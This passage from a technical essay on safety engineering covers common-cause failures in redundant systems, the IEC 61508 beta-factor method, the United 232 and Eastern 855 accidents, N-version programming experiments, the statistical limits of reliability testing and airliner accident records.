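Few plants have enough records of shared failures to calculate β, so part 6 of IEC 61508 provides a questionnaire for estimating it. In the 1997 draft, assessors answer yes-or-no questions about the equipment, add up the points and look up the corresponding β. For the electronics that decide when to act, a system earns 7 points if its channels use different electrical technologies, such as electronics in one and relays in another. It earns 3 for separate cabinets and 2 if the designers did not communicate with each other. Training the designers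 to understand common-cause failures earns 5, and testing the equipment against heat, vibration and other environmental stresses earns 20.

| Score | β for the deciding electronics | β for sensors and actuators |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |

A shared cause can disable channels at different times. If a common cooling fan stops, the channels warm up at slightly different rates, and the second may fail tens of minutes after the first. Equipment that tests itself every few seconds could detect the first failure and shut the plant down before the second. The method therefore triples some of the points for failures that frequent self-tests can detect, provided that an automatic shutdown follows. In one of the IEC's examples, two channels of different design have a β of 2 per cent for failures the self-tests cannot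 detect and 0.5 per cent for those they can.

The thresholds make the result look more exact than it is. Another example, with two similar channels and poor self-tests, scores 44.5. The 2 per cent row starts at 45, so β should be 5 per cent, but the draft's table gives 2 per cent in one line and 5 per cent in another for the same score.

The IEC acknowledged that it knew of no data on shared hardware failures for calibrating the method, and that the tables rest on engineering judgement. Such data are hard to collect, partly because two channels that fail half an hour apart may be recorded as two separate failures. The draft also calls the justification for deriving shared failures from the random failure rate "tenuous", though it reports that, in practice, equipment with more random failures tends to have more shared ones. One likely reason is that unreliable equipment needs more repairs,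 and a mechanic can introduce a fault during each repair.

The questionnaire covers only hardware, because the IEC considered it not feasible to model software failures this way. An engineer who applies a β of 1 per cent to two channels running the same program has therefore not allowed for a fault in that program.

The method's lower limit is probably more useful than the values above it. The IEC says that a value below 0.5 per cent for the electronics, or 1 per cent for sensors and actuators, would be difficult to justify. Adding electronic channels can therefore make the calculated figure at most about 200 times better than a single channel's.

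### Three aviation checks

Aircraft manufacturers have to show that the failures whose probabilities they multiply in a fault tree are independent, or that any remaining dependence is acceptable. The FAA describes three studies for this purpose.

Zonal safety analysis examines the aircraft one area at a time. Analysts look at everything installed in, say, the tail or the bay under the cockpit, including equipment with unrelated functions. They ask whether a failure that is harmless in itself, such as a leaking pipe, could damage something nearby, such as a computer. They also check how the wiring is routed and supported, and whether a mechanic working on one system could disturb another.

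Particular risk analysis starts from an event outside the systems, such as a fire, a bird strike, a burst tyre, lightning or the break-up of a fast-spinning machine. For each event, analysts trace everything it could damage, directly or through a chain of effects.

In common mode analysis, engineers look for a single error that could cause all the failures that the fault tree combines, whether in specification, design, manufacture, installation or maintenance. Two computers in separate bays with separate power supplies would pass the other two checks, but common mode analysis should reveal that both contain the same faulty chip.

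The FAA's examples of common causes include some protective equipment. A device that guards against overheating can disconnect several components at once, and a failed sensor can send wrong data to every system that relies on it.

These studies do not produce a probability. They show whether the analyst may multiply, and they can miss a cause that nobody thinks of.

### United 232: one burst, three hydraulic systems

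Three separate hydraulic systems moved the DC-10's control surfaces, and crews trained to fly with only one working. On 19 July 1989, the fan disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart at cruising altitude. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), fragments cut the pipes of two hydraulic systems in the right side of the tail. The third system's pumps were mounted on the engine itself, and the break-up tore away parts of the pump assembly and its hoses.

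The pilots could steer only by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, but the aircraft broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died, one of them a month later.

Before certifying the aircraft, the FAA required design features to minimise the damage from a burst engine rotor. In July 1970 the manufacturer, Douglas, replied that the engines and systems were isolated and arranged so that the chance of a failure in one damaging the others was "extremely remote". The FAA accepted this sixteen days later. Douglas, the FAA and United also thought a total loss of hydraulic power so unlikely that crews needed no procedure for it.

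The separation did protect against some failures, since a leak in one system could not drain the other two. But all three systems had parts in the tail, within reach of debris from the same engine. Suppose, for illustration, that each system failed by itself on one flight in 10,000. Multiplying the three probabilities would predict the loss of all three on one flight in a trillion. If an engine burst cut all three once in 100 million flights, the true probability would be 10,000 times higher.

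Such bursts were not especially rare. Industry surveys counted 203 cases between 1976 and 1983 in which parts broke out of an engine, or about one every two weeks, and about one in eight caused significant or severe damage. Large airliners had also lost several hydraulic systems at once before:

- In 1971 a Boeing 747 hit approach lights as it took off from San Francisco and lost three of its four systems.
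- In 1981 a fan assembly escaped from the tail engine of a Lockheed L-1011 and disabled three of four.
- In 1985 a badly repaired pressure bulkhead failed on a Boeing 747 in Japan. The aircraft lost all four systems, and more than 500 people died.

None of these events began with a fault in a hydraulic system, so no one could have predicted them from the failure rates of pumps and pipes.

The NTSB concluded that Douglas should have protected the hydraulic systems better and that the certification requirements should have given more weight to random engine debris. The FAA did not publish a method for predicting where the debris would go until 1988, almost twenty years after the DC-10 was designed. The damage to Flight 232 did not match the predictions of even this new guidance, which assumed that a disk would break into three pieces and only one would hit the aircraft.

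The NTSB saw no inherent safety advantage in adding more hydraulic systems of the same kind. It asked for research into backup controls with a different power source. The FAA required every DC-10 to have a valve that shuts off the tail section of one hydraulic system if that system's fluid runs low, so that the crew keeps some control through the wings.

### Eastern 855: one mistake, repeated on three engines

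On 5 May 1983, an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 left Miami for Nassau with 172 people on board. During the descent, a warning light showed low oil pressure in the tail engine. The captain shut the engine down and turned back to Miami, where the weather was better. Then the low-pressure lights for the other two engines came on, and the oil gauges for all three read zero.

The crew concluded that the instruments were wrong. The NTSB's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) records that they told air traffic control the chance of all three engines losing their oil was "almost nil". The captain later put it at "one in millions I would think". The crew were in effect multiplying the engines' separate failure probabilities, which would have been reasonable if the failures had been independent.

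The crew did look for a common cause, but only for the gauge readings. The airline's technical centre told them that the oil quantity gauges shared an electrical supply. The flight engineer checked the circuit breaker and found nothing wrong. Five minutes after the crew reported faulty gauges, one of the two running engines stopped, and the other stopped five minutes later. The aircraft glided from about 13,000 feet to 4,000 feet over the sea before the pilots restarted the tail engine. They landed at Miami on that engine, and nobody was hurt.

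Mechanics had fitted a magnetic plug without its rubber seals in the oil system of each engine. Airlines regularly remove these plugs to look for metal particles, an early sign of engine trouble. Without the seals, oil leaked out of all three engines. The engines had separate oil supplies, but each needed the same maintenance job.

Similar mistakes had happened before. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-84-8 and -9* (1984) lists 12 earlier oil-loss incidents on this type of engine at Eastern in under two years. Eight led to the shutdown of one engine, and in three of those the plug had no seals. After the first four incidents, the FAA had the airline change its written instructions for the job. The agency's chief maintenance inspector for Eastern treated each later case as one mechanic's error and agreed to retraining or discipline.

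Records like these give a failure rate for one engine, but not how often the same mistake will affect all three. Suppose mechanics leave out the seals once in 10,000 times. If the omissions were independent, all three engines would lack seals once in a trillion checks. But a mechanic who misunderstands the job on one engine will probably misunderstand it on the next. If one omission in ten extended to all three engines, all three would lack seals once in 100,000 checks, which is ten million times as often.

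If different people had serviced the engines on different days, the mistake would have been much less likely to affect all three. In the IEC's questionnaire, this precaution earns only 2.5 points, an eighth of the points for environmental testing.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Separating channels in space or time does not protect against a software fault if they all run the same program. One proposed remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a program to the same specification and the system acts on the majority result. If the programs fail independently, three fairly reliable ones can make an extremely reliable system.

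In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of the independence assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million randomly generated inputs and compared its answers with a reference program's.

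Most of the programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1 per cent of the inputs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the average failure rate as 0.0007 per input. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 of the million inputs. They actually did so on 1,255, and on some inputs as many as eight programs failed.

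Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 per cent confidence level. If the programs had been independent, there would have been less than a 1 per cent chance of an excess this large. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at that level.

Supporters of N-version programming, including the group at the University of California, Los Angeles, that developed it, objected to how the experiment was run. They argued that students had written small programs with too little testing and without the strict development rules the method requires. They therefore attributed the shared failures to careless development rather than to the method itself.

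Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested whether separately written programs fail independently and had not claimed that using several versions was useless. They also pointed out that other experiments had found coincident failures. Butler and Finelli agree that later experiments confirmed Knight and Leveson's result.

The criticism is a good reason not to apply the tenfold excess to professionally written flight software. Better development would probably have removed some of the shared faults. But it would also have removed faults that affected only one program, and there is no reason to expect the remaining faults to be independent. Multiplying the failure rates requires evidence of independence, and the students' inexperience is not evidence of that.

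### Why hard inputs defeat different programs

The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment had not copied from one another, but their programs still failed on some of the same inputs. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained such failures in 1985 by noting that some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others, and tend to be hard for everyone. Several of the shared failures in the experiment involved awkward geometry, such as comparing two nearly equal angles with limited numerical precision.

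Eckhardt and Lee gave each input x a difficulty θ(x), the chance that a program chosen at random from all those that might be written would fail on it. For any given input, two separately written programs fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². To get the overall chance of a joint failure, we average this over all the inputs the system will meet:

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

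The first term on the right is the product that independence would give. The variance measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs, and it can't be negative. The chance of joint failure therefore exceeds the product unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose no program fails on 99 per cent of inputs, and each program has a one in ten chance of failing on the rest, which are harder. Each program's overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 10^-3. Multiplying the rates of two programs would give a joint failure rate of 10^-6, but the true figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10^-4, a hundred times higher. If the first program fails, the input must have been a hard one, so the second program's chance of failing rises from one in a thousand to one in ten. Two AI filters that both struggled with the same kind of disguised request would likewise fail together more often than the multiplied figure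 suggests.

The result depends on the same inputs being hard for both programs. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that if the teams use different methods, and the inputs that are hard with one method are easy with the other, the programs can fail together even less often than independence predicts. This is a reason for teams to use different algorithms as well as work separately. But an analyst can't use it to choose a figure, because nobody can measure how hard every input would be for programs that might have been written.

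### Why testing cannot establish independence

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered three programs that each give a wrong answer on one run in a million. The system takes the majority answer, so it fails when at least two programs are wrong on the same run. If the programs fail independently, this happens on about 3 × 10^-12 of runs, or 1.1 × 10^-8 times per hour at one run per second. Without assuming independence, their estimate is anywhere from zero to about 10^-2 per hour. The individual programs fail equally often in both cases, so almost all of the claimed reliability comes from assuming independence.

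Running the programs together and counting joint failures can fail to reveal that the failures are not independent. Suppose each program fails at 10^-5 per hour, and two fail together at 10^-7 per hour. In a hundred years of testing, there would be a 92 per cent chance of seeing no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10^-10 per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

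An experiment can disprove independence when joint failures are common, as Knight and Leveson's did, but it cannot confirm independence at a level such as 10^-9 per hour. To meet that target, a system needs every pair of its programs to fail together less often than 10^-9 per hour. Confirming this would take about as much testing as measuring the failure rate of the complete system, and the separate programs were supposed to make that much testing unnecessary.

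A mathematical model that allowed for some dependence would face the same difficulty, because its user would have to know how joint failures depend on quantities that are easier to measure, such as the failure rates of the individual programs. Butler and Finelli argue that only experiments could establish that relationship, and that feasible experiments can establish it only for much less reliable software. The relationship may be different at 10^-9 failures per hour than at 10^-4.

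Tests cannot confirm independence between hardware channels at these levels either, but engineers have a better physical argument for it. They can put the channels in separate boxes with separate power supplies, isolate them electrically and shield them from their surroundings. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that physical faults in such channels are independent. They do not extend this assumption to design faults. Those faults come from mistakes in human reasoning, and physical separation does not prevent two programmers from misreading the same sentence.

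## Can testing show that a system meets such a target?

Testing can support a target such as 10^-3 or 10^-4 per demand, but not 10^-9 per hour for equipment that runs continuously. Demonstrating 10^-9 per hour would take about three billion hours of operation without a failure. Nobody can test a system for that long before it enters service, so regulators approve software on other evidence, and engineers disagree about how strong that evidence is.

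### Three divided by n

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. To find the highest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5 per cent:

e^(−np) = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system passes 3,000 trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure probability p is about 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If p were any higher, the system would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every trial. For 99 per cent confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3. The same rule works for continuous operation, with hours in place of trials.

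| Target per hour | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence | One copy running non-stop, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3 × 10^3 | 4.6 × 10^3 | 4 months |
| 10^-5 | 3 × 10^5 | 4.6 × 10^5 | 34 years |
| 10^-7 | 3 × 10^7 | 4.6 × 10^7 | 3,400 years |
| 10^-9 | 3 × 10^9 | 4.6 × 10^9 | 340,000 years |

If one failure occurs during the test, the 3 rises to 4.7, so the test has to run more than 50% longer. The imaginary fleet of 5,000 airliners, flying 15 million hours a year, would take 200 years to fly three billion hours.

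### More copies, fewer bugs, faster tests

Butler and Finelli looked at several ways to shorten the test, the most obvious being to run many copies at once. They took a requirement of 10^-9 for a ten-hour mission, or about 10^-10 per hour, which is ten times stricter than aviation's figure. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 100 copies on test, the average time to the first failure would be about 11,400 years, and with 10,000 copies it would be 114 years. They thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies. For aviation's 10^-9 per hour, 10,000 copies would still have to run for 34 years without a failure to reach 95 per cent confidence.

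Another approach, called a reliability growth model, is to fix each bug as it appears, plot the falling failure rate and extend the curve. Butler and Finelli applied one to an earlier experiment, in which a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, their requirement is a failure probability of 2.8 × 10^-15 per input. On that trend, the program would meet this requirement after 23 fixes, but the programmers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd bug to appear. For the experiment's other five programs, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The calculation also assumes that the trend holds for another eleven orders of magnitude.

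The waits between failures grow because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first, and once they are fixed, the remaining ones cause failures less often. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times longer. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to gain confidence that it has not is to run the repaired program for a long time.

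There is an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. A test has to cover a certain number of inputs, not a certain number of hours. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate these average waits for the first failure:

| Inputs in real use | Average test time |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 32 years |
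| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

A test run without failures must last three times as long to give 95 per cent confidence, or about four years for a system that takes one input a day. This doesn't help with flight controls, which take ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli also consider the table optimistic, because slow systems usually do more work on each input and the tester needs time to check the answers.

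Testing is more practical for emergency equipment, because emergencies can be simulated far more often than they occur. Testing a shut-down system against a target of 10^-4 failures per demand requires about 30,000 simulated emergencies. At one a minute, this takes about three weeks, even if the real plant has only one emergency in ten years.

### What a clean record should do to a belief

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as results come in. They first considered an observer who has no idea of the rate and treats all values as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will survive another t hours is:

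t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and about one chance in a thousand of running for another million. An observer must see a billion failure-free hours before the system has an even chance of running for another billion.

An observer who starts out more confident can reach a stronger conclusion, but mostly because of the starting belief. For example, an observer might want to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system has a 50 per cent chance of running for a million hours without failure. In Littlewood and Strigini's two worked examples, the observer must already have put that chance at 46 per cent or 50 per cent before the test, so the test contributes almost nothing.

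The starting belief could come from the developer's track record, but track records are short. If a company's methods have succeeded on all of n past projects, and we knew nothing about the methods beforehand, the chance that they succeed on the next one is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance that the new system misses its target. The calculation also assumes we know that the ten earlier systems met their targets, which nobody could have checked if the targets were 10^-9 per hour.

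### Faster computers and the problem of judging results

Later writers often said this work set a fixed limit, usually 10^-4 or 10^-5 per demand, on the reliability anyone can credibly claim for software. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini replied that they had never set one. They called a universal limit absurd, because safety-related software ranges from a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system to the networks that run air traffic control. The limit for a system depends on what it is, what evidence people can collect about it and how much they know about similar systems.

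Cheap computing has extended what testing can show, because engineers can now run huge numbers of tests on a simulated copy of the equipment. But they then have to ask whether the simulation behaves like the real equipment and whether the "oracle", the program or person that judges each result, is always right.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes tests of a control algorithm already in military use. A simple set-up ran 320 test cases a second on each processor core. At that rate, a 32-core computer could take less than four hours to try all of the roughly 134 million possible inputs to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags. Because such a test covers every input, it needs no statistics.

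The software alone could have run about a million cases a second, so the oracle took nearly all the time. The oracle is also the weak point of the evidence, because three million passes give a bound of 10^-6 only if it would have caught every failure. If the oracle's author and the programmer misread a requirement in the same way, the oracle will pass every resulting error.

### Aviation's answer: levels without failure rates

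Most airliner software has far too many combinations of inputs to test them all, so aviation regulators rely on development assurance levels. In DO-178C, the software standard of the US aviation body RTCA, the level depends on the worst failure condition the software could contribute to. Level A is for catastrophic conditions, B for hazardous, C for major, D for minor and E for no safety effect. Developers must meet 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D. At level C, for example, their tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

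None of these levels represents a failure probability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes RTCA's warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". RTCA considered methods of predicting software reliability and found none whose results it could trust.

An analyst still has to enter a failure rate for the software in the fault tree. According to Ashmore, analysts commonly choose one so low that the software barely affects the result, which can lead engineers to work on the wrong part of the system. In Ashmore's example, a program and a mechanical device back each other up, and the device has a failure rate of 10^-2. A third component can cause the accident alone, at a rate of 10^-5. If the program practically never fails, the third component is the main danger. But if the program's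 failure rate is really 10^-2, the program and device fail together at a rate of 10^-4, ten times that of the third component. An estimate within a factor of ten would be enough for the engineers to see where to work.

Littlewood and Strigini were more critical of the aviation approach. They wrote that the rules require a very low failure probability, but because nobody can prove that it has been achieved, regulators adopt "some other, insufficient method of certification". They recommended designing plants and vehicles so that no software has to be that reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time did not allow claims of a failure probability below 10^-4 per demand for safety-critical software.

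Experts could not agree that the evidence supported even a failure probability of 10^-4 for the main computer-based protection system at the Sizewell B reactor, according to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). A review of the whole plant found that 10^-3 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection. The regulators accepted 10^-3, and extensive testing after the reactor was licensed supported that figure.

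### "Proven in use"

IEC 61508 lets developers use operating history as evidence for existing software. An annex to part 7 lists how much failure-free operation each safety integrity level (SIL) needs, based on applying the 3/n rule to the strictest end of each band. For SIL 3 in continuous use, the figure is 3 × 10^8 hours at 95 per cent confidence, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 10^-8 per hour.

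*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) describes a typical attempt to use such a record. A client has logs of about 10^8 hours in which an operating system performed a safety function without failing, and wants to use the operating system for a SIL 3 function. The 3/n rule bounds the failure rate at 3 × 10^-8 per hour, which is inside the SIL 3 band even though the record is shorter than the annex requires. Ladkin and Littlewood think the claim still fails, because the conditions for using the rule don't hold.

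One condition is that the inputs in the new application must have exactly the same distribution as in the old one. For an operating system, a single input is everything that arrives between start-up and shut-down, including its timing. These sequences almost never repeat, so even 10^8 hours cover only a tiny part of the possible sequences. Earlier runs must also not affect later ones. The Linux kernel breaks this condition because it leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to help generate random numbers. Finally, somebody must have noticed and recorded every failure.

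Small departures from these conditions can matter a lot. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The developer's operating logs would not normally include this combination. If the new plant occasionally produces it, the software will occasionally fail, even if all its other inputs match those in the logs. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer. No amount of failure-free operation with GPS available would have revealed this dependence.

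The operating history must also come from a single version of the software. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a book chapter on evaluating critical systems, says that nearly 500,000 hours without a failure or an update would support only a failure rate of 10^-5 per hour at 99 per cent confidence, which is the weakest rate the standard recognises for continuous operation. The chapter concludes that the conditions make the annex "all but inapplicable in most cases".

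The conditions are realistic for a protection function that returns to a known starting state after each demand, such as some reactor shut-down systems. Even there, failures may cluster if one difficult input tends to follow another. If each result repeated the one before, a thousand passes would provide no more evidence than one. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, analysed a nuclear protection system and found that assuming independent tests can make the assessment extremely optimistic. Their method lets assessors state how much they doubt the assumption, then calculates how much that doubt reduces the reliability they can claim.

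### Should design errors have probabilities at all?

Daniels and Tudor argue that the 3/n rule is usually wrong for software because the chance of failure changes from one run to the next. A program that counts its runs in a 16-bit memory location can work 65,535 times and then fail on the next run. If a program that mishandles leap years had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without fault for 35,040 hours and then failed on 29 February 2020.

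Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that neither example meets the rule's conditions. The counter carries information from one run to the next, which engineers can prevent by resetting the memory. The date is an input to the second program, and 29 February was not among the inputs anyone had observed. Ladkin agrees with Daniels and Tudor that engineers cannot simply look up the required hours in the IEC's annex.

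The leap-year example is a much stronger objection to the rule for a fleet than for one copy of the program. After 35,040 hours without a failure, one copy gets a bound of about 9 × 10^-5 per hour, and its actual rate of one failure every four years, about 3 × 10^-5 per hour, is within that bound. A thousand copies running over the same four years would log 35 million hours and get a bound of 9 × 10^-8 per hour, and then all of them would fail on the same day. Ladkin's answer still applies, but it means that engineers must know which inputs matter before they count the hours, and the GPS case shows how easily they can miss one.

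A failure rate is meaningful even for software that always does the same thing with the same input, because nobody knows when an input that triggers a failure will arrive, though this doesn't make the rate any easier to measure. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, distinguish deterministic from predictable behaviour in reply to the more basic objection that such software cannot fail randomly.

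Daniels and Tudor are among the engineers who accept that nobody can demonstrate 10^-9 and conclude that aviation is right to approve software on the quality of its development. As evidence, they report that in nearly thirty years of airline service, no airliner was lost with passengers aboard because software developed to the standard failed to meet its requirements. They would strengthen the process with formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a program matches its specification.

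The engineers who reject probabilities for design faults altogether tend to be dissatisfied with the present process as well, and want stricter practices.

Littlewood and Strigini disagree with both groups. They want one probability for how often the system fails and another for how confident anyone should be in that figure. If the analysis shows little reason to be confident in 10^-9 before a system enters service, they regard this as useful information, not a fault in the method. The case for stating the confidence is strong, because a regulator who approves the system relies on some level of confidence anyway. But the stated confidence is only as good as the judgement behind it, and a precise-looking figure may hide how weak that judgement is.

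### Putting a number on doubt

Bishop and colleagues show how much a small doubt can matter. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure that a system's probability of failure on demand is below 0.0005 and can't say anything more detailed. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the system is either exactly at 0.0005 or, with a probability of 1 per cent, fails every time. The chance that it fails on the next demand is then:

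0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0105

This is 21 times the figure the assessor was nearly certain of, and almost all of it comes from the 1 per cent doubt. To claim 10^-3 on this basis, the assessor would need to be 99.91 per cent sure that the true figure was below 10^-4. To claim 10^-9 per demand, the assessor's doubt would have to be less than one in a billion.

Even a short test helps. One success rules out a system that always fails. After 50 successes, the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails about once in 50 demands, which would pass all 50 only about one time in three. The assessor can now claim 0.000573, close to the original 0.0005. More testing brings the claim closer to 0.0005 but never below it, because the assessor has expressed no belief about lower values.

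In this approach, called conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can justify and calculate the worst conclusion consistent with them. This also shows how much an ordinary Bayesian result depends on unstated assumptions. In Salako and Muhammad (2025), *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, an assessor wants to be 99 per cent sure that a system will handle its next 46 demands. If the assessor starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this starting belief gives to three broad ranges, and assumes the worst within each, the requirement rises to 46,861. With one failure during the test, the requirements become 9,229 and 52,320.

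Some starting beliefs about a system's reliability are so vague that, after a single failure, no amount of later success can show that the system meets its target. Salako and Muhammad accept that demonstrating ultra-high reliability is often infeasible. Their method would need starting beliefs strong enough to influence the result, and someone would have to justify them.

### The probability of perfection

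An assessor may find it easier to judge whether very simple software has any faults than how often it would fail. The chance that it has none is called its probability of perfection. Littlewood and Rushby applied this idea to a system with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. Channel A is complex and certainly has faults. Channel B does only one thing, such as shutting the plant down, and is simple enough that it may be perfect.

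Multiplying the failure probabilities of two programs is unsafe because the inputs that defeat one often defeat the other. But a perfect program has no difficult inputs. Whether channel B is perfect does not depend on which demand arrives, so it is legitimate to multiply A's failure probability by the chance that B is imperfect. To be cautious, the calculation assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* gives an example:

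- Tests show that channel A fails on one demand in 1,000.
- The assessor puts the chance that channel B is imperfect at 1 in 1,000.
- The assessor allows 10^-5 for a common cause that defeats both, such as a misunderstood requirement.

The probability that the whole system fails on a demand is then:

10^-5 + (10^-3 × 10^-3) ≈ 1.1 × 10^-5

Testing the whole system to this level would take about 270,000 failure-free demands at 95 per cent confidence, while testing channel A to a failure probability of 10^-3 per demand takes 3,000. As with duplicated hardware, most of the remaining risk comes from the common cause.

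An assessor who is 90 per cent sure that a program has no faults can be at least 90 per cent sure that it will never fail, however many hours the fleet flies. If the assessor relied on a failure rate instead, the same assurance over 300 million hours would require a rate of about 3.5 × 10^-10 per hour, which would take more than eight billion hours of testing to show. Testing still helps with the 10 per cent chance that the program has faults, because it rules out faulty versions that fail often.

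Evidence for a figure such as 90 per cent, or 1 in 1,000 for channel B, is hard to find. The assessor has to judge whether the proof-checking tools are sound and whether the specification is complete and consistent. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to test the theory that following a standard justifies a certain confidence that software has no faults. Assessors could use that confidence to predict failure-free operation. A single failure in service would refute the claim of perfection, and the assessor would have to go back to estimating a failure rate.

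## What do accidents and fleet records say about the aviation targets?

British regulators set a limit of 10^-7 per flight hour for all catastrophic system failures together, and airliners now have fatal accidents from system failures at about a tenth of that rate. The limit of 10^-9 for a single failure condition is too low for any one aircraft type's record to confirm, but a record can show that an estimate was badly wrong, as it did for the battery of the Boeing 787 and the flight controls of the Boeing 737 MAX. In both cases, the error came more from an assumption behind the estimate than from the arithmetic.

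### Fatal accidents per flight hour

Counts of fatal accidents depend on which flights they include. For 2025, Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) lists three among jets heavier than 60,000 pounds, excluding those built in China or the former Soviet Union. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, counts four on scheduled flights. The *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, lists eight because it also covers charter flights and many turboprops. The rates are 0.09, 0.11 and 0.21 fatal accidents per million flights, respectively. With an average flight of 2.4 hours, the range is about 4 × 10^-8 to 9 × 10^-8 per flight hour.

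Boeing's count, the lowest, leaves out the deadliest crash of 2025. An Air India 787 lost power after take-off from Ahmedabad that June and crashed, killing 260 people, two-thirds of the deaths ICAO counted for the year. Boeing omits accidents whose cause is officially undetermined, and the Flight Safety Foundation reported that the investigation was continuing when ICAO released its figures in July 2026.

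A single year has too few fatal accidents for a reliable rate. Over the ten years to 2025, Boeing counts 31. Its regional figures imply about 285 million flights in that time, or roughly 650 million hours:

31 ÷ (6.5 × 10^8) ≈ 5 × 10^-8 per flight hour

British regulators started from a rate of 10^-6 in the 1960s, so fatal accidents are now about twenty times rarer.

A panel of industry and government specialists gives each fatal accident one main category. It put five of the 31 under system or component failure, two of them involving engines. That is 16 per cent, not far from the 10 per cent the British regulators had guessed. But the categories are not clear-cut. The two 737 MAX crashes began with the same malfunction, yet only the Ethiopian Airlines crash is among the five. Boeing's table for Asian and Pacific airlines lists no system failures, so the Lion Air crash must be under loss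 of control. Adding the Lion Air and Air India crashes would make seven, although investigators may yet trace the Air India crash to something else.

### The total limit

If catastrophic system failures occurred at 10^-7 per hour, 650 million hours would produce about 65 of them. Five to seven fatal accidents from system failures give a rate of about 10^-8 per hour. With seven accidents, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 2 × 10^-8, so luck cannot explain why the rate is below 10^-7. Even if system failures had caused all 31 fatal accidents, the rate would be only half the 10^-7 limit.

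The comparison isn't exact. It includes engine failures, some of which have their own certification rules, and it leaves out system failures that could have killed people but did not. The fleet also includes designs much older than the FAA's numerical guidance, which dates from 1982. Boeing's list for 2025 includes a 46-year-old 727. The record measures how safe the world's airliners are, but it is only indirect evidence of whether the modern certification rules made them safe.

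It also shows that the old total has become loose. If regulators repeated the British calculation with today's accident rate, keeping the 10 per cent share and the hundred failure conditions, the limit for each condition would be 5 × 10^-11 per hour, one-twentieth of the present limit.

We can't infer from a total of about 10^-8 whether individual conditions meet the 10^-9 limit. If an average airliner has a hundred catastrophic conditions, their average rate is about 10^-10. With only five, the average is 2 × 10^-9, which is over the limit.

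### One condition on one type

If an aircraft type has flown 10^8 hours and a particular failure condition has never occurred, the 3/n rule gives a 95 per cent upper bound on that condition's rate of 3 × 10^-8 per hour, thirty times the limit. The table shows how likely this record would be at different true rates.

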